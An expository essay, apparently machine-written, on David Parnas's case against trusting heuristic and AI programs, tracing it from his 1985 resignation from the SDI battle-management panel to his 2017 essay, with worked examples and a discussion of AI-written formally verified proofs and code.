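# David Parnas's "The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence" (2017)

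## Parnas's case against AI in missile-defence software, 1985 to 1988

David Lorge Parnas is a Canadian software engineer, born in the United States in 1941, who has worked since 1969 on how to write programs that other people can rely on. In his essay *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM in October 2017, he argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because its methods produce untrustworthy programs, whose makers cannot tell when they will fail. He first made much of this argument in 1985, when the question was whether software could run a defence against nuclear missiles.

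Parnas's best-known idea is information hiding, which he explained again in a 2018 interview with the computer scientist Peter Denning. A designer identifies the decisions likely to change, such as the layout of a table in memory, and confines each to a small, clearly identified part of the program, so that the rest still works when the decision changes. Parnas has also campaigned for precise documentation, and he had worked on military software himself. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild a real-time program using the methods academics recommended, to see whether those methods worked. They expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. He also helped develop the battle computer program of the A-7 fighter-bomber, according to Mohr's 1985 New York Times report, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

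### The panel and the resignation

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". Sensors in space and on the ground would detect a launch and track the missiles, and weapons would shoot at them during their flight. Battle-management software would coordinate the system by distinguishing warheads from decoys, assigning targets to the weapons and checking which shots had hit.

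In *SDI*, Parnas (1988) recalled that the Pentagon office in charge invited him in May 1985 to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, at $1,000 a day. He went to the first meeting, spent two weeks writing position papers on the problems he saw, and resigned on 28 June. In the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, he said he was ready to stake his professional reputation on the project's failure.

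Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter, and two journals printed them later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). Four explain why software in general is unreliable, why the SDI software would be untrustworthy, why ordinary programming methods fall short and why research in software engineering would not fix this. Three consider AI, automatic programming and mathematical proof as proposed solutions, and the last criticises military funding of research. Parnas kept politics out of his argument. He had consulted on defence projects for years and had no objection to weapons as such.

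Parnas's argument uses the same terms in 1985 and in 2017. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do, which anyone can use to judge its behaviour. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb, based on experience rather than theory, that often gives a right answer but does not guarantee one. Parnas calls a program *trustworthy* if somebody can show that it behaves correctly in the situations it may meet, and if its limits are known and stated. A program could therefore be free of errors and still be untrustworthy, because nobody can know that it is free of them.

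### Why nobody could rely on the software

Parnas gave a mathematical reason why software is so much less reliable than other engineering products. He did not blame bad programmers, since the best ones have the same trouble. Continuous functions describe an analogue device such as an amplifier, so a small change in its input causes a correspondingly small change in its output. An engineer who has tested the device at a number of points can therefore rely on it between those points, as long as its components stay within their normal range. Software is a discrete system, which jumps from state to state, and changing one bit of the input may send it down another branch to a very different result. Correct results on the tested inputs therefore don't guarantee correct results on the inputs between them. Testing every input is also impractical. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about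 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second.

Like software, computer hardware is discrete and has an enormous number of states. But it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Programs have no comparable repetition. According to Parnas, it helps to divide a program into small modules and to use logic where other engineers use continuous mathematics. But the modules still interact in more ways than anyone can keep in mind, and the logical expressions that describe a program are often harder to understand than the program itself.

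All this is true of any large program, yet people use large programs every day. Parnas thought they can do so because programmers do not expect to get a program right the first time. They test and correct it, and a company releases it when new errors turn up slowly enough for its managers to accept.

Parnas argued that SDI's software could not be reliably specified, because it had to recognise targets and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of battle. A realistic test would have required a nuclear attack. Military programs had become reliable through repairs made while they were in use (Parnas mentions programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam), but SDI's would have had to be repaired during a war of 30 to 90 minutes. Designs that tolerate the failure of their parts would not solve the problem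 either. He had seen them succeed only where failures were predictable, rare and independent, where there was spare capacity, and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions. He concluded that nobody would "be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

### AI-1 and AI-2

Some people in the programme hoped that AI could write the software that human programmers could not. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office said that new AI systems would have to write it, and that debugging it "would have to be AI too". An early electronic digest on computer failures, Neumann (1985), *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, carried his remark in August 1985.

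Parnas began his essay on AI by distinguishing two common definitions of the term, which he called AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is heuristic or rule-based programming: developers study human experts, usually by asking them for their rules of thumb, and write a program intended to follow those rules. Parnas noted that what counts as AI-1 changes over time, and that we stop thinking of a program as AI once we see how it works. In the Middle Ages, people thought that arithmetic required intelligence, but today we consider it mechanical.

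A program can meet one definition and fail the other. Take a speech recogniser that uses Bayesian mathematics, which is to say that it calculates which words are most probable given the sounds. It is AI-1, because recognising speech used to take a person, but it is not AI-2, because its method comes from probability theory and not from anybody's rules of thumb. Parnas's contrasting example is a rule-based program that generates parsers for what computer scientists call precedence grammars. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a text, such as a line of program code. The generator is AI-2 because it uses heuristics, but it is not AI-1, because an algorithm for the task already existed. (The 2017 essay returns to a program of this kind.)

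Parnas did not object to AI-1, and he thought some of the work he had seen was outstanding. But the people who did it studied the physical and logical constraints of their problem, as any engineer would, and most of what they found was specific to that problem. He could not identify any technique unique to the field that might be useful for SDI.

Parnas called AI-2 "dangerous". He wrote that the rules one gets by studying people turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. The developers then work by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case that the old ones do not handle. The result is usually a program whose behaviour is hard to predict and poorly understood. Parnas's remarks on the number of states suggest why, though he does not spell it out. The developers write each new rule with one case in mind, but it applies wherever its condition holds, including in cases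 that the program used to get right. Thirty rules that may each apply or not give about a billion combinations, and the developers have looked only at the few that went wrong, so they can go on patching for years without being able to predict the next failure.

Parnas had also examined the claims of individual AI-2 researchers and had always been disappointed. He found that their heuristics handled a few obvious cases. Each researcher gave a spectacular demonstration on those cases and left the rest to future researchers, but the improved program never appeared.

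Advocates' stock reply was the expert system, a rule-based program that stands in for a specialist. According to Parnas, they always cited the same example of one used on real problems by people other than its developer, a program that worked out configurations for VAX computers. A VAX consists of well-understood components, so this looked to him like a problem for an ordinary algorithm. He had also recently read a paper reporting that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare", badly structured and therefore hard to change.

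Most of this is Parnas's own testimony. He gives no failure rates, and he identifies neither the systems that disappointed him nor the paper on the VAX program. He says that ordinary programs also grow by trial and error, so the contrast with AI-2 is partly one of degree; he trusted heuristic programs "even less" than unstructured conventional ones. But there is also a difference in kind. A programmer who patches an ordinary program falls short of a standard that software engineers recognise, whereas the AI-2 researchers Parnas describes accepted patching as the proper method. If the only specification is to do what the expert does, it is hard to say what a finished program would be. SDI may have lacked even an expert to interview, since Parnas asked whether anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys by looking at missiles in flight.

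### Proofs and automatic programming

In 1985 Parnas was nearly as sceptical of program verification as he was of heuristics. Verification is the attempt to prove that a program meets its specification. The proved programs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long and performed well-defined mathematical tasks. They also avoided side effects (changes that one part of a program makes to data outside itself), which practical programs need. He had seen no proof for anything like a program that modelled the earth's gravity field. Programs that run in parallel and share memory were even harder to verify. A long proof that only its author has read deserves little confidence, since even mathematicians publish proofs with errors.

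The main obstacle to proving SDI's software correct was the lack of a specification that anyone could trust, rather than size. A proof shows that a program agrees with its specification. Even if somebody had written a specification, a flawless proof would not have shown that a program satisfying it would stop the missiles. Automatic programming, in which a computer produces the program from a specification, fails for the same reason. Parnas also thought "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one currently available.

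### The replies of 1985

John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had helped to found AI research and had devised some of the main methods of proving programs correct, thought the critics were claiming an authority they did not have. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) wrote of the SDI program that they had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". He offered AT&T's telephone switching program as a counter-example. It had 50 million lines, while the Fletcher Report, an earlier Pentagon study, had estimated the SDI program at 6 to 10 million instructions. He said AT&T's program had worked as soon as the company turned it on, though nobody had tested it in "battle". He added that engineers could prove parts of the SDI program correct and could simulate conditions more stressful than a real attack. In a draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) from the following week, he argued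 more generally that no principle of computer science forbids 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code.

Parnas answered in Neumann's digest that McCarthy was criticising something he had not read. His claim was that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged", or know that its specification is right, not that nobody could write and debug such a program. This is a good answer to the point about principles, and it is the version of the argument worth defending. But McCarthy had not invented the stronger claim. In the introduction to his essays, Parnas writes of systems that "cannot be built", and he had told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe anybody was going to build this one.

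The telephone example is weaker than it looks. Telephone callers, unlike an enemy facing a missile defence, are not trying to defeat the system. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1988 that large systems, including the long-distance telephone network, had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. It saw a significant probability that missile-defence software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. This account takes both findings from the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which set out to rebut them.

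Martin Moore, a software analyst, described a better case in the same Neumann digest. He had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys errant missiles. Nobody could test it fully without blowing up a missile, but he still judged the risk of failure acceptably low. His example shows that full-scale testing is not always necessary. But his system dealt with American missiles whose makers wanted it to work, whereas Parnas's argument rests mainly on the enemy's freedom to choose the conditions.

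The panel that Parnas had left took him seriously and hardly disagreed with him about AI. One member, Charles Seitz of Caltech, told the Los Angeles Times that he was "not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible". Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August, reported in Neumann's digest that its members accepted Parnas's assessment that neither present techniques nor AI, automatic programming and verification combined could produce the Fletcher Report's software. The panel's own report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), says that none of these would be enough by itself and that the software would certainly contain errors.

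The Eastport Study Group rejected the assumption that the system had to be so demanding. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first, with tight coordination of the whole system, and left the software to be added afterwards. The panel proposed a loose hierarchy of battle groups that could largely act on their own. It estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent, mostly by preventing two weapons from firing at one target. Giving it up would make the software much simpler and allow it to be tested in pieces. Military planners never test a whole nuclear arsenal. They fire one missile 20 times, find it on target 16 times, and apply that rate to the whole arsenal, which is legitimate because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. A defence made of nearly independent groups would allow the same inference, so the panel thought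 a "trustworthy" system was possible.

This is the most serious reply Parnas received, because it addresses testing as well as building. Its weak point is the assumption that the battle groups are independent. If every group uses the same routine for telling warheads from decoys, a new decoy that fools one group will fool them all, even if the routine has passed a thousand tests against older decoys. The panel saw part of this problem and recommended different designs for the same function. It also wanted research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, which would make using different designs much less effective.

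Parnas and Seitz debated the matter publicly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later in 1985. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, reduced the exchange to two sentences, "We can't test it" and "We can build it", and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas. That may be a fair verdict on the debate, but it is slightly unfair to the panel's report, which offered a way to test the system. The proposed method did not, however, deal with an enemy who can change the decoys.

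### From missile defence to engineering in general

Three years later, in *Why Engineers Should Not Use Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas (1988) extended his case beyond missile defence. He complained that people discuss AI in poor terminology and exaggerate what it and expert systems can do, and that its basic research has more to do with philosophy than with practice. Many of the supposedly revolutionary techniques, he wrote, amount to "cut and try", and engineers should not expect to get trustworthy products from them. His most important conclusion, he thought, was that conventional systematic analysis and sound engineering practice can solve many of the problems to which people were applying heuristics.

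The wider target calls for a different argument, because the three obstacles to the SDI software don't apply to something like a pump controller, which an engineer can usually specify, test under realistic conditions and repair in service. The case against heuristic programs then rests on the claims that nobody knows when they will fail and that a better method is available. The second claim is strong where an analysis of the problem exists, as Parnas believed it did for configuring a VAX. If nobody has found one, the engineer has to choose between a heuristic program and no program.

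## The 2017 argument: when a program may rely on rules of thumb

Before Parnas's essay appeared in Communications of the ACM in October 2017, the magazine had printed several articles on whether AI threatens humanity, mainly through superintelligence, meaning machines that far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, thought that a runaway "intelligence explosion" contradicted what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. They urged their colleagues to focus on nearer problems, such as programming errors, cyberattacks and badly managed handovers between people and machines. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, wrote that the case for existential risk seems to rest mostly on mere logical possibility, and that the real threat is the loss of jobs.

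The article closest to Parnas's is *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) by Alan Bundy, an AI researcher in Edinburgh. Bundy argued that the danger lies in machines that are too dumb. A program that beats everyone at Go looks intelligent, so people trust it outside the one area where it works. Like Parnas, he wanted AI systems to recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and to warn their users. But Bundy thought that AI differs from other software mainly in what people expect of it, while Parnas blamed the way programmers build it.

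Bundy's argument also depends on AI systems being narrow. In the magazine's letters column, Abramson and Bundy disagreed about how long they would stay narrow, and Bundy replied that general intelligence still looked distant. Language models now write both mathematical proofs and programs, so his premise is out of date. Parnas's argument doesn't depend on that premise, because a program can do many things well even if nobody knows when it will fail.

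### The argument

The reasoning in the Communications of the ACM essay is scattered among anecdotes, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A heuristic program sometimes gives a wrong answer, and the people who write such programs rarely work out the conditions under which it does.
2. People can use rules of thumb safely, because most of them will refuse when a rule suggests something stupid.
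3. Computers execute their programs unquestioningly, so they lack this protection.
4. Computers therefore need programs that somebody can show to behave correctly in any situation that might arise. The documentation should state the program's domain of applicability, which is the set of conditions under which its makers know that it gives correct results.

Conclusion: nobody should trust a program whose correct results depend on heuristics.

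Bundy gives a good example for the second premise. A moonrise and a flock of geese have both set off missile early-warning systems, and a person in the loop could stop any retaliation. But this protection works only when the mistake looks stupid. A nurse will notice if a program recommends a hundred times the usual dose of a drug, but may well miss it if the program recommends twice the right dose. People's sense of what is stupid is also a rule of thumb, so Parnas is comparing one unproved safeguard with no safeguard.

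The fourth premise does not follow from the others alone, because a proof is not the only protection. A person could check the program's answers. Parnas partly answers this by arguing that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them, and may then miss a failure or be unable to manage without the program. Dietterich and Horvitz describe the same problem in aviation, where misunderstandings have led to accidents when pilots took over from autopilots. A second program could also check the first. The essay does not discuss this, although it is one of the best ways to meet Parnas's demand.

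A program can meet this demand without handling every case. A program that calculates the load on a steel beam may be valid only within a certain temperature range. It is trustworthy if its documentation states the range and it warns anyone who enters a temperature outside it. Parnas also makes an exception for unimportant answers. He considers AI harmless in a "personal assistant" if the owner can tolerate an irrelevant reply.

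Parnas described three kinds of AI research: imitating people to learn how the mind works, writing programs that play games, and trying to show that useful products can work by human methods. In *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a talk in Montreal, Parnas (2018) wrote that only the work on practical products concerned him, and called it "risky and often naive". A bad chess program loses games, and a bad model of human thinking misleads some psychologists until an experiment shows the error, but people rely on products they are not in a position to check.

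Parnas has two separate complaints about such products, and his argument depends on the second. First, he thinks that imitating people is rarely the best way for a computer to do a job. Dubhashi and Lappin agree, pointing out that engineers build jets, not machines that fly like birds. Second, he thinks that heuristics are untrustworthy, an objection that applies whether or not they were copied from people. Machine-learning programs, whose behaviour comes from data, often follow no human method, yet Parnas counts them as heuristic and says that they may fail in unusual situations.

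### Two safe uses

The essay allows heuristics in two situations. In one, the specification permits several acceptable solutions, and the heuristic only chooses among them or orders them for the user. For example, if a school will accept any timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once, a program may use a rule of thumb to pick one of those timetables. A poor rule would give the school a less convenient timetable, but still an acceptable one.

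In the other situation, the heuristic speeds up a search that will either find a solution or establish that there is none. A program that solves sudoku puzzles may guess which square to fill first. A bad guess slows the program down, but if the program goes back and tries every alternative, it still finds the solution or shows that the puzzle has none. In 2018 Parnas added that the heuristic must "not change the result". The addition matters because a search for the best solution can end with one that is merely good.

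The same slide has a shorter rule, which he phrased as a commandment: use heuristics only when the correctness of the results does not depend on the heuristic choices being correct. This rule is more general than the two cases above it because it also covers a program that guesses an answer, checks the guess by a reliable method and reports nothing if the check fails. Such a program differs from the search Parnas described in 2017 because it may give up without establishing that there is no solution.

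### A worked example

Route-finding shows how much can depend on a small property of a heuristic. Suppose a program must find the shortest route from town A to town D, and there are four one-way roads: A to B (1 kilometre), B to D (10 kilometres), A to C (3 kilometres) and C to D (2 kilometres). The route through B is 11 kilometres long and the route through C is 5.

A simple rule of thumb is to always drive to the nearest next town. From A this leads to B, and the only road from B goes to D, for a total of 11. The rule works on many maps, and the user gets no sign that it has failed on this one.

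Dijkstra's algorithm gives 5. It keeps a list of the towns it has reached, with the shortest distance from A found so far, and always continues from the nearest of them. The list begins with B at 1 and C at 3. Continuing from B adds D at 11. C is now the nearest, and the road from C lowers D's distance to 5, at which point the algorithm can stop. When the destination is the nearest town on the list, every other unfinished route is already at least as long, and extending it can't make it shorter because no road has a negative length. This proves that the algorithm works for every such map, so there's no need to test the program on each one.

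A* search (pronounced "A star") adds a heuristic to this method. It ranks each town by its distance from A plus an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose the estimates are 9 for B and 2 for C. B then has a total of 1 + 9 = 10 and C has 3 + 2 = 5, so the program continues from C and reaches D at a distance of 5. It stops there without trying the road out of B. On a map with millions of junctions, skipping towns can save most of the work.

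The estimate for B was wrong, since the true distance from B to D is 10, but the error did no harm. If the estimate for C is changed from 2 to 9, however, C's total becomes 12, so the program continues from B and reaches D at 11. Because 11 is less than 12, it stops and returns the longer route, the same bad answer that the rule of thumb gave.

A* always finds the shortest route if no estimate exceeds the true remaining distance. Suppose the program has so far found only a route that is too long. Some town on the best route is still waiting on the list, and its total cannot exceed the length of the best route, so the program must continue from that town before it can stop. An overestimate can push C so far down the list that the program stops before continuing from it. Engineers can prevent this by using the straight-line distance as the estimate, because no road is shorter than the straight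 line between its ends.

So the safety of A* depends on a proved property of the estimate. This is a small difficulty for Parnas's definition of heuristics as rules that theory does not support, because theory does support the one property that a correct result requires. Everything else about the estimate can come from experience. His 2018 rule seems best read the same way, as allowing any heuristic choice, however bad, provided that somebody has shown that bad choices cannot make the result incorrect.

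Dietterich and Horvitz mention GPS route planning with A* as an example of AI in everyday life. Parnas also mentions navigation devices, but as an example of what computers achieve when they do not imitate people. He told his Montreal audience about an early AI researcher who studied how people find their way through a maze and wrote a program that used the same method. It performed worse than a Dijkstra-style algorithm that the researcher had never heard of.

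### Proofs written by AI

Today the most impressive programs that meet the 2018 rule are those that write mathematical proofs. A language model has learned from data how proofs tend to go, so in Parnas's terms it is a heuristic program, and any step it writes may be wrong. But if it writes the proof in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can mechanically verify each step and reject the proof if a step is wrong, so the error doesn't lead to a false theorem.

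In November 2026 AI settled a well-known problem, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in this way. A polytope is the counterpart, in any number of dimensions, of a polygon or a cube, and its flat sides are its facets. Its diameter is the number of edges needed to travel between the two corners that are farthest apart. A cube has three dimensions, six facets and a diameter of 3. The conjecture was that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and facets. It matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, which in its textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges.

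The mathematician Gil Kalai led polymath3, a public collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in 2010. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026), he reported that OpenAI had released a disproof on 24 November. It shows that there are polytopes whose diameter outgrows every polynomial.

Sophie Huiberts, who researches the simplex method, accepted the result at once. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, she wrote that she had not read the proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She also passed on an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody could test the result by building such a polytope and counting its edges, so all confidence in it has to come from the proof.

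In 1985 Parnas put little faith in long proofs that only their authors had read. Huiberts trusts a proof she has not read at all, and rightly, because Lean has checked every step. She does not extend this trust to the AI system itself. *OpenAI Math Collection*, an index of OpenAI's results from October 2026, quotes the company's warning that some of the results without a formal proof "could have issues".

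These proofs satisfy the 2018 rule, but they fit the 2017 description of a safe search less well, because a model that fails to find a proof may have missed one. Only a disproof would settle the question, as it did for the Hirsch conjecture. A program that sometimes returns nothing is acceptable in mathematics but not in a car's braking system, which has to act within a tenth of a second.

### Programs written by AI

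The same arrangement works for software. A model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a verifier accepts or rejects the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications in three verification languages. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean. When a model fails, the user gets no verified program, which is much better than getting a wrong one, so a 27 percent success rate is less alarming here than it would be for an ordinary program.

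By 2026 such proofs were far larger than the small ones Parnas knew in 1985. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging service Signal. The proofs verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using the company's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 existing open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 points at which testers feed data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type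 of processor and the Linux operating system. These limits are very nearly what Parnas means by a stated domain of applicability. The proofs show only that the code will not crash or misuse memory, and a library that does neither can still compute the wrong answer.

A verifier can only compare a program with the specification it receives, so passing verification may show little about whether the program is correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification only requires the result not to be negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it.

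Vempaty and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code on a standard set of small programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 attempts, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no clause stating what the result should be, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a definition in the specification. They note that a clause can be meaningful without such a reference, and that the original method did not require general guarantees. They object to reporting the 99.1 percent as a measure of correctness.

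Their own system requires every verified program to refer to a separate specification, which the AI also writes. But 11.5 percent of the verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 14.8 percent on another still failed hidden tests. A wrong specification is an obvious possible cause, though not the only one. When a model writes both the specification and the program, whether the result is correct again depends on a heuristic choice, which Parnas's 2018 rule forbids. Somebody still has to check that the specification is right. That is fairly easy for the Hirsch conjecture, which takes a few lines to state, but much harder for a hospital's record system.

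### What changed between 1985 and 2017

Much of the 2017 essay repeats what Parnas wrote when he left the missile-defence panel, including his distrust of demonstrations and his preference for analysing the problem mathematically. He dropped the labels AI-1 and AI-2 but kept the idea behind them, as he still accepted that the term "AI" might hide a sound mechanism.

In 1985, however, Parnas was discussing only one weapon system. He began to widen the argument in 1988, and by 2017 he was discussing any practical product. His 2017 warning also covers machine learning, which his 1985 essay on AI did not discuss. The two safe uses are new as well, and they make his claim about heuristics narrower and easier to defend. In 1985 he wrote simply that heuristic techniques do not yield systems one can trust, and A* search would have been a counter-example.

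The 2017 argument also sets a standard that Parnas's earlier essays suggest is hard to meet. In 2017 he wanted programs that people can show to be correct in any situation that might arise. In 1985 he had written that the military software in daily use was "not likely to be correct", and that his own methods, tried on a Navy program, reduced errors without eliminating them. He had thought proofs workable only for small programs. If we apply the 2017 standard strictly, it rules out most conventional software as well as heuristic programs, so it gives no special reason to avoid AI.

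Parnas could reply that he never thought conventional software was good enough. In the abstract of his 2018 talk, he claims only that AI techniques will make systems "even less trustworthy than they are now". This comparison is easier to defend than the absolute standard, but it needs evidence about how often the two kinds of program fail, and the essay offers only anecdotes. He could also say that an ordinary program at least has a specification, or could have one, so people can recognise its errors and correct them. This reply is better, and it implies that the difficulty lies more in the task than in the method. AI-written proofs now make it much easier to show that a program meets a precise specification. They don't help when nobody can write one, as with a program that has to recognise a pedestrian, unless engineers are willing to specify a rate of correct answers instead.

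## The essay's examples and technical claims, and how they have held up

Parnas supports his argument mostly with stories from the 1960s, when he was a student and then a young professor. His essay in Communications of the ACM has only three references, one to Alan Turing and two to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He gives no source for the two dissertations he describes, the robot, the building study or the experiments on neural networks, and he admits that he cannot vouch for a story about a German psychologist. A single story like these can refute a general claim by counter-example, such as the claim that a program that behaves intelligently must work in a sound way. But the stories cannot show how often heuristic programs fail, because Parnas chose them and may have left out programs that worked.

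### Turing and Eliza

Parnas says that Turing did not propose a test for machine intelligence in his 1950 paper, and thinks the many people who believe he did have not read it. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one that an experiment could answer. In his imitation game, people put questions to a human and a machine and try to tell from the answers which is the machine. Parnas takes this as an example of a scientific question, not as a definition of intelligence. The passage he quotes supports him only in part, because Turing also calls the new question "closely related" to the old one.

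Weizenbaum's program Eliza, from the mid-1960s, imitated a type of psychotherapist who echoes the patient's words. It had no information about the topics of conversation and deduced nothing from what people typed. Some users still believed they were talking to a person, and others knew it was a machine but wanted to consult it anyway. Parnas concludes that Turing's game does not test intelligence, since a program that is clearly not intelligent could pass as human. This goes a little too far, because Eliza's users were not trying to work out whether it was a machine, as Turing's questioners would be. But Eliza shows that a convincing conversation is poor evidence of how a program works. That is enough for Parnas's argument, because he is concerned with whether a program is trustworthy, and an intelligent one could still give bad advice.

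### The penny-matcher

Around 1964 (1960, according to his 2018 slides), Parnas played penny matching against a small box built by fellow student Robert Dupchak. Each player chooses heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The box stored its opponent's past moves and was built on the assumption that patterns would repeat. It beat the students consistently, so they thought it must be very intelligent. But anyone who knew what was inside could defeat it. Parnas concluded that it would be dangerous to depend on such software in a serious application.

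Dupchak died before he could publish his work, but a simpler machine of the same kind is easy to analyse. Suppose the machine wins a penny when the choices match and loses one when they differ. It records what the player chose after their most recent heads and after their most recent tails, and predicts that they will do the same again. If a player alternates, the machine soon records that tails follows heads and heads follows tails, and it wins every round from then on.

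A player who knows the rule can keep the same record, work out the machine's next choice and do the opposite. Starting from the record above, with heads as the player's last choice, the game goes like this:

| Round | Player's last choice | Machine chooses | Player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | heads |
| 2 | heads | heads | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads | tails |
| 4 | tails | tails | heads |

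After the fourth round, the record returns to its starting state, so the player can keep winning indefinitely by repeating two heads, then two tails. This pattern is as regular as alternating heads and tails, but the machine cannot detect it because it looks back only one move.

A machine that tosses a fair coin has no such weakness. If the player chooses heads with probability p, the chance of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is always one half. The machine therefore breaks even on average against anyone, including someone who knows how it works, but it never does better than that. Against a student who chooses heads 70 percent of the time, a machine that always chooses heads gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies a round, while the coin gains nothing. The heuristic won more against the students who actually played than this provable method would have.

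The machine could get most of both advantages by predicting until it is ten pennies behind and tossing a coin from then on. On average it would never lose more than ten pennies to anyone, and it would still profit from most people's habits. The penny-matcher is therefore a good argument against relying on learned behaviour alone, but not against using it. Parnas gives similar advice in his 2018 slides, where he tells engineers to use physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness and collected data to improve performance.

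### Two dissertations

As a new professor, Parnas asked several famous colleagues how to recognise a good topic for a doctoral thesis. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, and Robert Floyd, a pioneer in the theory of parsing, each described a good thesis and a bad one. Newell's good example, a thesis presenting an AI program that generated parsers from grammars, was Floyd's bad one. Newell liked it because it showed that AI could solve practical problems. Floyd objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and that he could prove it handled fewer than known mathematical techniques did.

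This is the most useful of Parnas's stories because Floyd's objection is specific. The program had no stated domain of applicability, and a better method already existed. But the verdict depends heavily on that method already existing. Before Floyd's work, people had to write parsers by hand. A generator that handled some unknown range of grammars would have been welcome then, provided somebody checked the parsers it produced.

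The other thesis, from 1967, described a program that purportedly understood both drawings and text. A user drew geometric figures with a light pen and typed questions, such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. The program seemed to work when its author demonstrated it. Parnas, who was on the examining committee, tried it and repeatedly found examples on which it failed. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

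Simon's reply is reasonable for a research prototype, which only has to show that an idea can work. It would be no defence of a product, since some users are careless and some are hostile. Parnas's examples show that a demonstration by the program's author was nearly worthless as evidence of reliability, and this lesson still holds. We cannot infer from them how often an ordinary user would have run into a failure.

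### Asking people, changing the problem and modelling it

Parnas's teachers told him to design character-recognition programs by interviewing readers, for example about how they distinguished an "8" from a "B". The rules people proposed consistently failed, because people could recognize the characters but could not explain how. Parnas makes the same point with a story about a German psychologist who, after attending an AI conference, suggested translating "artificial intelligence" as *natürliche Dummheit* (natural stupidity), because the researchers believed what chess players told them about how they chose their moves.

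Both stories are evidence against the expert rules that Parnas called AI-2 in 1985, but not against machine learning, which needs many examples of an "8" and a "B" and no explanation of the difference. If anything, the stories are a reason to prefer machine learning to interviews.

In Parnas's assembly-line story, workers tossed their tools into a box, and human assistants found them when needed. A research laboratory tried to replace the assistants with robots, but the best vision programs could not find a tool in the heap. The laboratory then changed the problem by having workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded its location. Parnas concludes that it is wiser to modify a problem than to accept a heuristic solution. This is good advice for a factory, whose owner can tell workers what to do with their tools, but it is much less useful to a weather forecaster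 or the designer of a car that must recognise pedestrians.

Parnas also describes a study of temperature control in buildings. An AI program monitored individual rooms and turned on the heating or cooling as needed. Experienced engineers used a model of heat flow that took account of the building's orientation, the sunlight on its walls and the heat they absorbed. Their system anticipated needs, kept the temperature steadier and used less energy, but it could also pump heat from one part of the building to another. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the physical model from that of better equipment and information. A learning program with the same sensors and pumps might have done well too.

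### Neural networks and CAPTCHAs

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons. Parnas wrote that such networks can perform simple tasks but cannot do anything that conventional computers cannot, and that conventional algorithms had outperformed them in several experiments. Neural networks run on ordinary computers, so they add nothing to what computers can do in principle, but they can help an engineer who has no idea how to write a program in any other way. The remark about simple tasks was already out of date in 2017. By then AlphaGo, which relied on neural networks, had beaten the world's best Go players. The language models that now write verified proofs also rely on neural networks.

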